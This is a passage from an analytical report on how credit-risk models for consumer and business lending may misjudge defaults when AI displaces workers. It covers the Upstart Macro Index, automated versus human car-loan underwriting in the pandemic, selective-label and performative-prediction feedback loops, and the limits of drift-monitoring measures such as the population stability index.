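The returns do fit Girouard's account, though. Banks mostly kept the safer loans, and all their vintages through 2021 were on course to meet their targets. Investors bought the riskier loans and had the disappointing returns. This gap could appear even if the model's errors were proportionally the same for all borrowers. If defaults are 50% higher than predicted, a group with a predicted rate of 2% has one extra default per 100 loans, while a group with a predicted rate of 10% has five.

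### An index of economic conditions

In March 2023 Upstart began publishing the Upstart Macro Index, which estimates how much the economy is raising or lowering defaults on its personal loans. A value of 1 is the long-run average, and 1.25 means the economy is raising defaults 25% above that average. The latest reading, published on November 3, 2026, was 1.53. At that level, a borrower with a PD of 5% in average conditions would have a PD of about 7.7%.

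To calculate the index, Upstart adds the calendar date to a model that has thousands of facts about each borrower and loan. The model predicts whether a loan will be current, late or in default in each month of its life. Upstart then measures how the predictions change when only the date changes, and attributes the difference to the economy. Because the model includes early missed payments, Upstart doesn't have to wait the three to five months that usually pass between a first missed payment and a default.

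Upstart's index was 1.39 in January 2026 (Upstart, 2026). In June, Upstart reported a value of 1.49 for May, still below early 2024 levels (Upstart, 2026). Past values can change. In February, for example, Upstart began dating some partial write-offs from the first missed payment and recalculated the whole series. Anyone testing how well the index would have warned lenders in the past therefore needs the values published at the time.

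Upstart uses methods of this kind to adjust its predictions, which in turn change its interest rates and approvals. Models that adjust quickly can also react to noise. In the third quarter of 2025, after a small rise in the index, the models approved fewer applicants and set higher interest rates, and the share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. Upstart (2025) described this as "nothing more than a speed bump" and saw no material weakening in borrowers' finances.

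Upstart acknowledges that the index can't predict the economy. It would also measure the effects of AI only coarsely, because it is a single number for all borrowers. If AI doubled the default rate of a tenth of borrowers, and their risk had been average before, the index would rise by about 10%. A lender that raised every PD by 10% would overcharge most of its customers and still greatly underestimate the risk of the affected ones. Upstart's full models might tell the two groups apart.

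### Automated and human decisions on car loans

People who review loan applications might notice a change in the economy before a model has any data on it. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) tested this idea on US car loans. Most car lenders first run an application through an automated system, which approves it, rejects it or passes it to a credit analyst. Some lenders, such as Capital One and Ford Credit, automate nearly all their decisions, while analysts at Nissan's finance company make more than half of its decisions.

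Lenders that sell car loans through public securities must report each loan's performance every month, and the records include whether a person or a system made the decision. Analysts get the unclear cases, so comparing their loans directly with the automated ones would be unfair. Khoei therefore looked for credit scores at which the chance of an automated decision jumps, since applicants just above and just below such a cutoff should otherwise be similar. At Nissan, the chance rises by 16 percentage points at a FICO score of 720. At Volkswagen's finance company, it rises by 20 points at a score of 660 and by 24 points at 700.

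The next step is a difference-in-differences comparison. Khoei measured the gap in default rates between loans just above and just below the cutoffs, and then how this gap changed after the pandemic began. Most loans near a cutoff would have been handled in the same way on either side of it, so the change has to be scaled up:

effect of automation ≈ change in the default gap / jump in the automated share at the cutoff

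Khoei's sample has 179,968 new-car loans made from 2018 to 2022 to borrowers within 20 points of a cutoff. Khoei found no clear difference between automated and human decisions before the pandemic, but automated loans did worse afterward.

A second comparison, covering about 4.5 million loans across all credit scores, is between lenders that automate all their decisions and lenders that use both methods. The table gives the change in default rates for automated loans, or for fully automated lenders, relative to the others.

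| Default within | Nissan and Volkswagen, near the cutoffs | Fully automated lenders |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | +3.6 points | +1.2 points |
| 24 months | +9.1 points | +1.9 points |
| 36 months | +14.3 points | +2.6 points |

Relative to mixed lenders, the 12-month default rate at fully automated lenders rose by 0.8 percentage points among borrowers with above-median incomes and by about 1.6 points among those with lower incomes. The difference by credit score was larger, with almost no relative increase among borrowers with above-median scores and an increase 2.6 points greater among those with below-median scores. Fully automated lenders also raised their interest rates by about 0.4 points relative to mixed lenders, mainly for these borrowers.

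Khoei argues that analysts knew relief had inflated credit scores, expected layoffs in the industries the pandemic hit hardest, and approved smaller loans relative to the value of the car. Automated systems couldn't do the same until they had new repayment data. The gap narrowed within three years, which Khoei attributes to updated models. This explanation is plausible, but it remains an inference because the loan records don't include analysts' reasons.

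Khoei also suggests that lenders updated their models slowly because major changes typically needed approval from the CFPB, though most lenders may not have needed it. Upstart's updates faced such delays because it had a special letter from the CFPB about the use of its model. It asked the agency to end that arrangement in June 2022.

### Why the car loan estimates may be too high

The estimates near the cutoffs are very large for such safe loans. Khoei's averages imply that about 2.1% of the loans made before the pandemic defaulted within 24 months, and only about 0.6% of those made afterward. So few loans defaulted that an effect of 9.1 points can't apply to automated loans in general. At most, it could apply to the small group of loans whose handling depended on which side of the cutoff they fell on.

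A general fall in defaults could produce much of this estimate even if automated decisions were as good as before. Before the pandemic, 2.5% of borrowers just below the cutoffs and 1.8% of those just above them defaulted within 24 months, a gap of 0.7 points. If both rates fell in the same proportion, to about 0.7% and 0.5%, the gap would shrink to 0.2 points. The group above the cutoffs, which had more automated loans, would seem to have lost half a point of its advantage. Crossing a cutoff after the pandemic began raised the chance of an automated decision by only 5.6 points, and dividing the half point by 0.056 gives about 9 points, almost exactly the reported effect.

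The calculation is rough because it uses rounded averages. Khoei's regression adjusts for credit scores, but in the same way before and after the pandemic, so it would not remove this problem. Two useful checks would be to let the adjustment differ between the two periods and to measure changes in proportion to each group's earlier default rate.

The comparison between lenders adjusts for scores and incomes separately in each quarter, which should help. But the fully automated lenders started with a 36-month default rate of 2.2%, compared with 8.3% at the mixed lenders, so the mixed lenders' rate could fall further. The larger effects for borrowers with low incomes and low scores might have the same cause, since their default rates could also fall further.

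Other changes make the results harder to interpret. The share of automated decisions near the cutoffs rose from about 28% to 41%, by Khoei's averages, so the systems may have been approving a different set of applicants. The terms of the loans also changed. According to the estimates, the size of automated loans relative to the car's value rose by 57 percentage points more than that of human-approved loans. That is hard to believe when the average loan was about equal to the car's value, and suggests that scaling up small gaps gives unreliable numbers.

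A July 2025 draft of *When Models Fail* (2025) used 13,924 loans made between January 2019 and September 2020. It put the effect on 36-month defaults at 6.3 points, less than half the later version's estimate, and found no sign that automated loans had become larger. It attributed the result to lenders' failure to adjust, whereas the later version says human underwriters did adjust. The draft found no clear difference between lower- and higher-income borrowers. It did find a 28-point difference between the poorest and richest tenths, but that comparison used only 2,534 loans and the difference was borderline statistically significant.

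The number of lenders is also small. The comparison near the cutoffs uses two lenders, and a conference poster by Khoei (2026) lists 23 in the full data. If a few of the fully automated lenders had trouble for another reason, their trouble could look like an effect of automation.

Other studies that Khoei cites give some support to the idea that human judgment helped in the pandemic. In a randomized experiment by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, algorithms outperformed human underwriters on car loans in stable times, so people doing better in the pandemic would have been a reversal. In China, Bao and Huang found that delinquencies on online lenders' existing loans rose substantially in the six months after the pandemic began, while those on bank loans stayed stable. But online lenders and banks have different customers, and these loans were made before the shock, so the result is weak evidence about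 who made better decisions during it. Human judgment may well have helped in 2020, but Khoei's figures are too uncertain to show how much.

### What carries over to AI

The biggest difference between the pandemic and an AI shock may be the amount of government relief. In the pandemic example, a 15% chance of losing income produced a probability of default (PD) of only 1.6%, because relief kept most people paying. Suppose AI raises a professional's chance of losing income to 8%, and longer job searches raise the default rate after a loss from 30% to 40%. With no special relief, the PD would be 5.0%. Because relief kept defaults low in 2020, a lender can't take that year as evidence that its borrowers would withstand large job losses without it.

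Unemployment caused by AI may also last longer. Most people who lost their jobs in April 2020 were on temporary layoff and expected to return. An accountant whose work AI has taken over may have no job to return to. Pandemic data are therefore likely to understate how long incomes stay low and overstate how much they recover.

The two shocks also affect different borrowers. The pandemic mainly cost people jobs in restaurants, shops, travel and other in-person services, while many office workers could work from home. Loans from 2020 and 2021 would therefore be strong evidence that professional jobs are safe. If AI later makes those jobs less secure, adding pandemic loans to the training data could increase a model's error, even though they come from a period of very high unemployment.

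In March 2020 every lender knew that a shock had hit, and roughly which industries were in trouble. AI may change jobs gradually and affect some firms years before others. That would give lenders more time to collect repayment data and update their models, but no single event would prompt them to stop and review their lending. Credit analysts would also find it harder to use their judgment. During the pandemic they could see that a restaurant had closed, but they may not be able to tell which of two accountants AI is likely to replace.

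Repayment data would still arrive late in either case. Upstart's loans from late 2021 missed their targets because conditions changed after borrowers received the money, and even monthly adjustments to a model can't change loans that have already been made. If the government did respond to AI job losses with generous temporary relief, defaults could be low while the payments lasted and rise after they stopped, as in the pandemic.

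## Feedback between AI adoption, lending decisions and model data

When a lender retrains its model on recent loans, the new records reflect both how borrowers now behave and the lender's own earlier decisions about who got a loan and on what terms. If lenders start to treat AI exposure as a risk and lend more cautiously, they could fail to see how exposed workers really repay, or even cause some of the defaults they hoped to avoid. Researchers have measured some parts of these feedback loops and modeled others, but some parts are still conjecture.

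### Rejected applicants leave no repayment record

Repayment data can show a lender that its model underestimates default risk, but not that it overestimates the risk of applicants the lender rejects. Suppose a lender accepts applicants with a probability of default of at most 4%, and its model predicts 7% for applicants in occupations exposed to AI. The lender rejects them all. If only 3% would actually have defaulted, it has turned away good customers, and its loan records will never show the mistake. If the model had instead predicted 3% when the true rate was 7%, the lender would have approved them all and seen the extra defaults within a couple of years.

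Lenders see repayment or default only for applicants they approve, a problem called selective labels. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes the simple approach of training and testing the model on approved applicants as if they were the whole population. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), researchers have measured this part of the feedback loop and found that such tests systematically misstate how accurate a credit model is for all applicants.

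Making a few exceptions can create a different error. Suppose loan officers approve 100 of the 2,000 applicants, all with large savings that the lender doesn't record, and one of them defaults. The recorded default rate for exposed occupations is then 1%, although 3.1% of the other 1,900 would have defaulted. Reject inference fills in the missing outcomes by reweighting approved applicants or extrapolating from them, so here it would extend the 1% rate to everyone. Reweighting is impossible if the lender approves nobody in the exposed occupations.

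Lenders can recover some of the missing information by comparing decision-makers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one person may approve an applicant whom another would reject. Suppose a lender assigns accountants' applications at random to two loan officers. The stricter one approves 40%, of whom 2% default, and the more lenient one approves 60%, of whom 2.5% default. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, the extra 20% must default at a rate of 3.5%. The lender still learns nothing about the 40% whom both would reject. If both officers follow the same score, they approve the same people, so the lender can't use this method.

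Since mid-2023, loan officers at the lender in *The value of Man in AI and Man* (2026) have made the decisions on small business loans after receiving an AI recommendation, and they may approve applicants whom the AI would reject. When they do, the lender observes an outcome it would not have seen under full automation. But the officers choose these applicants for particular reasons, so the outcomes may be weak evidence about the average rejected applicant.

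Survey evidence suggests that AI exposure affects business lending, but whether consumer lenders have begun to reject people over it is conjecture. In January 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) asked banks how likely they were to approve loans to firms with different levels of AI exposure, compared with the beginning of 2025. GlobeSt's *AI Exposure Emerges as Factor in Bank Lending Decisions* (2026) reported that a moderate net share of banks were more likely to lend to firms that benefit from AI, while a majority were less likely to lend to firms that it harms. Banks that lend to fewer of the firms harmed by AI will learn less about how many of those firms would have repaid.

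### Predictions that help cause defaults

A lender can also make its own prediction come true. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that expects an applicant to be risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the predicted outcome.

Suppose the default rate among a lender's professional borrowers depends on the lender's last prediction:

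p(next) = 2% + 0.5 × p(predicted)

The 2% is the default rate that would occur if predictions had no effect, and the 0.5 is the strength of the feedback. If the lender starts by predicting 2%, then 3% of borrowers default. After retraining, the model predicts 3%, and 3.5% default. The default rate rises to 3.75% and about 3.9% in the next two rounds and settles at 4%, because 2% + 0.5 × 4% = 4%. If the lender started by predicting 10%, the default rate would be 7%, then 5.5%, then 4.75%, and would also settle at 4%.

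At a 4% default rate the model is perfectly calibrated, so a validator who compared predictions with outcomes would find nothing wrong, even though defaults are twice the 2% base rate. Defaults settle at the base rate divided by one minus the strength of the feedback, so the loop also magnifies outside shocks.

| Strength of feedback | Settled rate, 2% base | Settled rate, 3% base |
|---|---|---|
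| 0 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| 0.25 | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| 0.75 | 8.0% | 12.0% |

If AI raised the base from 2% to 3% and the strength was 0.5, the default rate would eventually rise by two points, from 4% to 6%. An analyst might attribute both points to lost jobs, although lenders' reactions caused one of them. The point caused by lenders would arrive slowly. If each round of retraining took two years, the default rate would still be about 5.75% after four years.

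Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the outcomes it helped to produce returns the same model. They prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if small changes in the model cause sufficiently small changes in the data and the measure of error meets certain conditions. In the example, the strength has to be below 1, because at 1 or above each round would add at least as much to the default rate as the round before.

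A stable model does not always have the smallest error. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the predicted score. The stable solution is μ/(1 − ε), where μ is the bias without any prediction and ε is the strength of the feedback. This has the same form as 2%/(1 − 0.5). The solution with the smallest error is μ/(1 − 2ε).

The two solutions differ even more for the lender. If a default counts as 1 and a repayment as 0, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome is 0.0384 at the stable 4%. If the model predicted 0% for everyone, this error would fall to 0.02. The prediction would be too low, but the resulting cheap credit would halve defaults to 2%. No lender could price loans that way for long, because it would have nothing to cover losses from the 2% who still default.

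*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) uses the term outcome performativity for cases in which predictions change outcomes but not the mix of people. In lending, this is concept shift that the lender has caused. Real lending decisions probably also change the mix of applicants, because a higher interest rate drives some of them away.

All of this is modeled. Even the test in *Performative Prediction* that starts from real data uses an assumed response to the model's predictions.

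### Is 0.5 a realistic strength?

The 0.5 is only an illustration. To measure the strength properly, a lender would have to vary prices or credit limits at random among similar borrowers and compare their defaults. Some arithmetic suggests that 0.5 is too high for loan pricing alone. On a $10,000 loan over three years, raising the interest rate from 12% to 13% adds about $5 to a monthly payment of $332. If the lender raised the rate by one percentage point because the borrowers' predicted default rate had risen by one point, a strength of 0.5 would mean that the extra $5 a month caused one borrower in 200 to default, and few borrowers have so little money to spare.

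Raising interest rates can increase a loan book's default rate without causing any defaults. In the theoretical model that Seru and colleagues used to explain subprime lending, safer borrowers have better alternatives and refuse a high rate, while the riskiest accept any offer, so the default rate among those who accept rises even if nobody's finances have changed. A lender's next model would learn the higher default rate whether the price rise caused defaults or only changed who accepted, so data on pricing and default can't measure the 0.5 unless they separate the two effects.

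Withdrawing credit could have a larger effect. The family in the earlier example has $40,000 in savings and severance and spends $5,500 a month, so it can last a little over seven months without income. An unused card limit of $10,000 would extend that to about nine months. If 15% of job seekers find work each month and families still without work default when their money runs out, about 23% default with the card and 31% without it. Cancelling the card therefore adds about 0.3 percentage points to the probability of default for borrowers with a 4% chance of losing their income, and about 0.9 points for those with an 11% chance.

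Suppose the lender cancelled those cards because its estimate of the PD had risen from 3.1% to 5%. The feedback strength would be about 0.17 in the first case and 0.45 in the second. So a strength near 0.5 is conceivable for households with no other credit, and the loop gets stronger as incomes become less secure. The card issuer may still gain from cancelling, because it avoids lending $10,000 to families that might default anyway, but the mortgage lender bears much of the cost of the earlier defaults.

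The closest measured evidence concerns Italian firms. Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi (2025) compared banks that use machine learning and big data to assess borrowers with banks that don't, adjusting for changes in each firm's demand for credit. A firm that has dealt with the same bank for years may pay more in normal times because it can't easily switch, but in a crisis the bank tends to protect it with more credit and lower rates. In a presentation of the study, Gambacorta (2025) reports that the banks using AI took less advantage of these relationships in normal times and gave firms less protection in the Covid crisis. Firms exposed to such lending had smaller gains in investment and employment from their bank relationships.

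This is evidence that how banks assess borrowers can affect jobs, which affect household defaults, but it doesn't provide a value for the 0.5. Only 9 of the 124 banks used AI at the start of the period, and another 5 adopted it later, so the results depend on a small group of banks that may differ from the rest in other ways. Khoei's study of car loans offers even less support for a strong pricing effect, because the rise of about 0.4 percentage points in interest rates at fully automated lenders adds less than $6 a month to a typical $30,000 loan.

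### When lenders stop asking

Lenders can also change what their data mean by collecting less information, as subprime lenders seem to have done when they sold more of their loans to investors before the 2008 crisis. Seru and colleagues distinguish hard information, such as a credit score, from soft information that a lender can't easily document for others. Their examples of soft information include how likely a borrower's job is to end.

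Collecting soft information costs money, since a loan officer has to interview the applicant or study the file. A lender that keeps its loans recovers this cost by avoiding defaults. Investors who buy loans can't verify what the loan officer learned, so they base the price only on hard information. Even if they paid a price that assumed careful screening, the lender could earn more by skipping the interviews and approving everyone with the right score. Investors anticipate this and pay less, so the lender has no reason to screen.

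The loan data fit this account. Credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the home's value explained only 3% of the variation in interest rates on subprime mortgages in 1997, but almost 50% by 2006. Seru and colleagues fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and applied it to later ones. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted within two years, 7.8 percentage points more than the model predicted. The error for 2006 loans was 25.5 points. Retraining the model on all loans through 2005 reduced it to 15.1 points, so more recent data helped but didn't fully capture how lending had changed.

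Falling house prices can't account for the error on the 2004 loans, because national prices had not fallen over those loans' first two years. Seru and colleagues also gave their model the actual change in house prices after each loan was made, which no forecaster could have known, and about half the error remained. From 2003 on, errors were smaller for loans with full documentation of the borrower's job, income and assets, for which soft information matters less. The average error was close to zero for poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitization had grown much.

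The change in pricing and the model's failure were measured, while the decline in lenders' screening is inferred from the pattern of errors. A similar loop involving AI is conjecture, but lenders who sell their loans still have an incentive to screen less. A loan officer may know that a large local employer is replacing its accountants with AI. If investors pay the same price for a loan to any accountant with a given credit score and income, the lender gains nothing by acting on that knowledge.

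Borrowers can also change what recorded data means. If lenders began giving accountants lower credit scores, some accountants would describe themselves as finance managers, and the default rate recorded for finance managers would move toward that of accountants. Perdomo and colleagues treat this kind of response, known as strategic classification, as a special case of performative prediction.

### Credit for firms, less income for workers

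AI adoption may make a firm more likely to repay its loans but its employees less likely to repay theirs. The evidence on firms comes from Buchetti and colleagues, who found that a rise of one standard deviation in attention to AI corresponded to a cut of about 5% in the probabilities of default that euro-area banks assign in highly exposed industries, for example from 2% to 1.9%. They used about 6.8 million credit register records from 2021 to 2024 and measured attention through Google searches and Wikipedia page views. The cut was about 7% for firms that use relatively little labor and 3% for labor-intensive ones.

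Knowledge of an exposed industry made banks more optimistic about its firms. Banks with at least a tenth of their business lending in such an industry lowered their estimates of its firms' default probabilities by 11% to 16% more than other banks lending to the same firms. The differences between the banks' estimates haven't predicted later defaults so far, so it is unclear which banks were right.

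Market leaders shared in the improvement, but their probabilities of default (PDs) rose by about 8% relative to those of the smallest firms in the same exposed market, and they had about 3.8% less drawn credit than those firms. In any quarter, each of their bank relationships was 1.2 percentage points more likely to end, against an average chance of 7.1%. Over the following year, leaders' usual advantage in avoiding late payments narrowed by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points.

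Buchetti and colleagues can't tell whether banks foresaw the late payments or were reacting to early signs of trouble. Reduced lending could also have caused some of the late payments, since firms with less credit may find it harder to pay on time, but a 3.8% reduction seems too small to explain many of them. Some leaders may also have wanted to borrow less, and the study doesn't separate firms' demand for loans from banks' willingness to lend.

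US bond investors seem to disagree with the European banks. In *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk*, Gandhi, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, credit spreads (the extra yield on a company's bonds over US government bonds) were nearly 0.08 percentage points wider for each standard deviation of a firm's workforce exposure to AI. On the roughly $1.74 trillion of bonds from highly exposed firms, that comes to about $1.4 billion a year in extra interest, though the same firms' shares gained value.

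AI adoption can make a company's shares more valuable and its bonds less valuable. Suppose a company owes $80 million and its assets will be worth either $90 million or $110 million, with equal probability. Bondholders get their $80 million either way, and shareholders get $20 million on average. If AI changes the possible asset values to $60 million and $150 million, the average rises from $100 million to $105 million, but bondholders' expected payment falls to $70 million while shareholders' rises to $35 million. Bondholders can lose money if a restructuring fails, but they get no more than they are owed if it succeeds. Consistent with this, Gandhi and colleagues found larger effects on spreads for firms that were closer to default or relied more on labor.

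The conflict with the European results is smaller than it looks. Companies that issue bonds tend to be large and established, like the market leaders whose PDs improved least. Bank PDs cover one year, whereas a bond's spread reflects several years of risk and the extra return investors demand for uncertainty. Both studies also found that labor-intensive firms were viewed less favorably.

Cheaper bank credit could help firms replace workers, whose own loans then become riskier. Suppose a bank has $100 million in loans to firms that adopt AI, with a probability of default (PD) of 2% and a loss of 40% on each default. If the PD falls by 5%, to 1.9%, expected losses fall by $40,000 a year, and the bank may be willing to lend more. Now suppose the firms use the money to replace 100 employees, each with a $300,000 mortgage. If 8% of them default and lenders lose 20% of the balance, the loss is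 $480,000. Other lenders hold most of those mortgages, so the bank may never connect its lending to those losses.

The lower PDs are measured, but the claim that they lead to job losses is conjecture. The largest reductions were at firms with relatively little labor to replace, and firms that become safer borrowers might expand and hire. In the January survey, banks did expect most types of consumer loan to deteriorate during 2026, though not necessarily because of AI. The Citrini scenario extends such a loop into an economy-wide spiral. In a Bank for International Settlements paper on AI and finance, Korinek, Shreeti and Stein consider both an optimistic and a disruptive scenario for the wider economy.

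### Employers that check credit reports

Missed payments might also make it harder to find the next job. With an applicant's written permission, US employers can generally get a version of the person's credit report that shows debts and late payments but no score. Some states restrict the practice. Employers have most reason to check people who will handle money, so a displaced accountant is more likely to face a check than a displaced graphic designer. If the accountant loses an offer because of a late payment, the search takes longer and the accountant may miss more payments.

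This loop is conjecture for workers displaced by AI, and it is probably weaker than the others. Suppose half of employers check credit reports and a fifth of those reject an applicant with late payments. The applicant loses one offer in ten, which lengthens the expected job search from six months to about 6.7. The loop also starts late, because a family with seven months of savings has a clean report until the savings run out.

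Long job searches damage credit, so people with damaged credit may have longer searches on average even if no employer looks at a credit report. Comparing search times by credit history could therefore overstate the effect of employer credit checks. A better test would compare displaced workers in states that restrict these checks with those in states that don't, before and after the restrictions took effect.

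### Many lenders, one score

Each of these loops would be stronger if many lenders made the same decisions. Suppose three lenders each reject 30% of accountants. All three would reject only 2.7% of accountants if they judged applicants independently, but 30% if they used the same score and cutoff. The accountants rejected by all three can't borrow from any of them, so none of these lenders learns whether they would have repaid.

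Shared scores could also strengthen the performative loop. Suppose each lender's prediction has a feedback strength of only 0.2, because a borrower who loses one source of credit can usually find another. One lender acting alone would raise a 2% base rate to 2.5%. If three lenders raised their predictions together and the effects added up, the combined strength would be 0.6 and the rate would settle at 5%. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes research in which several models that retrain at the same time also settle at stable points under certain conditions. A stable point can still be harmful, as in this example, where the rate settles at 2.5 times its base level.

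When one lender cuts a borrower's credit because of their occupation, the borrower can look riskier to every lender that uses the credit file, even though neither FICO nor VantageScore includes occupation. Suppose the accountant from the first example owes $4,000 on cards with total limits of $20,000, so 20% of the available credit is in use. That example's formula gives a PD of 2.8%. An issuer that is nervous about office jobs then closes an unused card with a $12,000 limit. The accountant still owes $4,000, but the share in use rises to 50% and the PD to 3.9%. If a second issuer responds to the worse file by cutting its limit by $2,000, the share reaches 67% and the PD 4.7%. A bank that lends only to borrowers with a PD of up to 4% would now reject the accountant.

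Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, warn of a similar problem with AI in finance generally. They compare relying on a few pretrained AI models to relying on a limited set of credit-scoring models. Institutions that use similar models hold similar risks and may react to a shock in the same way, which makes lending expand more in good times and contract more in bad ones. Institutions could also react abruptly if they discover that the models are failing. The researchers argue from how such systems work and don't measure how far credit scores have made lenders tighten together.

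An ECB study from November found that institutions relying on the same technology could face shared risks even if they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). Banks are also exposed through borrowers whose businesses AI is changing. A bank and its competitors could therefore misjudge those borrowers at the same time and for the same reason.

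Competition should limit these effects. Lenders set their own cutoffs and combine bureau scores with their own data, so a bank that can identify accountants with secure jobs could profit by lending to people its rivals reject. This is harder in the mortgage market, where many lenders rely on the underwriting rules of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. If those rules became stricter about some kinds of income, lenders that sell loans to the two companies would have to follow them, even if they knew the borrowers well enough to disagree.

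## Detecting a change before the defaults arrive

A lender can't fully check a probability of default (PD) until the performance window has ended. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a business with 100 new customers and an average PD of 5% over 12 months. If the model is right, about five will default, but the business has to wait a year to count them.

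Suppose accountants start to lose their jobs more often in January 2027. A lender with a 12-month window won't have complete results for its January loans until January 2028, or for the whole year's loans until the end of 2028. Loans made in 2026 would show part of the effect sooner, but their results would also cover months before job losses rose. Supervisors expect banks to monitor their models in the meantime, but the data available immediately are mostly new applications, which show who is applying but not whether they will repay, so concept shift can go unnoticed.

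### The population stability index

The usual check on new applications is the population stability index (PSI). To calculate it, an analyst divides applicants into groups, such as income bands or score ranges, and adds up one term per group:

PSI = sum of (p − q) × ln(p / q)

Here q is a group's share of applicants in the reference period, usually the sample used to build the model, and p is its share now. A term is zero if the share hasn't changed and positive if it has risen or fallen.

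For the two-group lender whose professionals fall from 50% to 30% of borrowers, the PSI is:

(0.3 − 0.5) × ln(0.3 / 0.5) + (0.7 − 0.5) × ln(0.7 / 0.5) = 0.102 + 0.067 = 0.17

By custom, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and more than 0.25 a substantial one. These thresholds go back to Edward Lewis, author of *An Introduction to Credit Scoring* (1994), but du Pisanie and colleagues note that they are hard to justify statistically. A PSI of 0.17 might lead a cautious bank to investigate even though every PD is still right. But when the professionals' default rate rises from 2% to 7%, the PSI stays at zero because p equals q in both groups.

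An important change in applicants can produce only a modest PSI. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (Shivogo, 2025) uses lending data for 2015 to 2024, at least partly simulated, in which unemployment among borrowers jumps from about 5% to over 15% in the recession years. If borrowers are grouped only as employed or unemployed, a rise in unemployment from 5% to 15% gives a PSI of 0.12, barely above the lower threshold.

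The default rate in these data rises from about 15% in 2015 to over 23% in 2024, yet the AUC of models retrained every year stays between 63% and 66%. Because the data are partly simulated, they show that default rates can rise without much change in how well a model ranks borrowers by risk, but not how often this happens in real lending.

The PSI can also rise when borrowers haven't changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's file for marketing, everyone gains an enquiry and looks riskier. Two real changes may also offset each other, so the average PD stays the same even though the applicants are quite different.

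*A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) also measures the change in predicted risk. It divides the original applicants into ten equal groups by probability of default (PD) and counts how many new applicants fall into each. This helps a lender judge whether a change in the mix of applicants matters, but the PDs still come from the old model.

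### Monitoring without outcomes

Combining several measures does not remove the blind spot. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested this on 590,540 real online card payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent. The study contains no loans, but fraud detection has a similar delay, since customers may report a fraudulent payment weeks later. Solozobov trained a model on the first 30 days and monitored it over five later 30-day periods, using a single number that combined changes in the scores, changes in the inputs and the model's uncertainty.

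Solozobov tested the monitoring number on artificial changes to the data. The number responded in all five periods when noise was added to the inputs and when both inputs and outcomes changed, but in none when only the outcomes changed. In the last period of the outcomes-only test, the recorded fraud rate was 0.2% instead of 3.4%, but the monitoring number was the same as for the unaltered data.

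Even the successful detections came from an easier test than a real lender would face. The test counted a change as detected if the number differed by more than 0.05 from its value for the same period without the artificial change, a value no lender would have. Without any artificial change, the number still fell from 0.75 to 0.29 over the five periods, mainly because its formula lowers it for old and incomplete outcome data.

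*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026), a companion study, applied similar measures to 1.37 million real LendingClub loans. Reversing the outcomes of up to 25% of the loans produced no response. This was certain in advance because none of the measures uses outcomes, and Solozobov presents it as a check on the software. The unaltered loans are more informative, and the table compares them with loans from 2008, the year used to train the model.

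| Loans made in | Default rate | PSI of scores | PSI of characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 13% | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 2011 | 15% | 0.24 | 1.40 |
| 2013 | 16% | 1.03 | 1.89 |
| 2015 | 20% | 0.62 | 1.44 |
| 2017 | 27% | 0.82 | 1.68 |

The PSI of characteristics was far above 0.25 every year, and the combined alarm stood at "critical" from 2011 to 2018, which gave a manager little reason to act in any particular year. A lender that updated its model and its reference period would have had fewer alarms. The PSI of scores was higher in 2013, when 16% of loans defaulted, than in 2017, when 27% did. The later default rates may be too high if the data leave out loans that were still open, but the size of the PSI was still a poor guide to the rise in defaults.

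Solozobov suggests comparing the predictions of two or more models. If a model trained on loans up to 2021 and one trained on more recent loans used to agree about accountants and now disagree, the lender has reason to look more closely. This works only if one model has learned something that the other hasn't. If the accountants' new defaults are in neither training sample, the two models will probably agree and both be wrong.

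### False alarms

A lender that wants to monitor accountants separately may have only a few dozen applications from them each month. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) measured how often common methods give false alarms on samples of this size. Singh simulated the monitoring using about 30,000 real census records with 14 characteristics, not loans. On each of 30 simulated days, Singh drew a random batch from the same records, so any alarm was false. The table gives the average number of days with an alarm.

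| Records per day | PSI above 0.2 | Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test here compares one characteristic in two periods, unlike the KS statistic that compares defaulters with repayers. The classifier is trained to distinguish new records from old ones.

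Much of the PSI's unreliability on small batches is due to chance. With ten groups and a large reference sample, random variation produces an average PSI of about 9 divided by the number of new records. That is 0.18 for 50 records, close to the alarm threshold, but only 0.045 for 200. A lender that receives 50 applications a month from accountants could therefore get a PSI alarm nearly every month by chance.

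A useful method must catch real changes as well as avoid false alarms. When Singh shifted people's ages by up to 20 years, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the affected days and the classifier on up to 46%. Another method, maximum mean discrepancy, gave very few false alarms but missed nearly all the real changes. Singh also reports that stricter thresholds, which adjust for the number of tests, cut false alarms substantially, but this is doubtful because the detailed results list identical counts with and without them.

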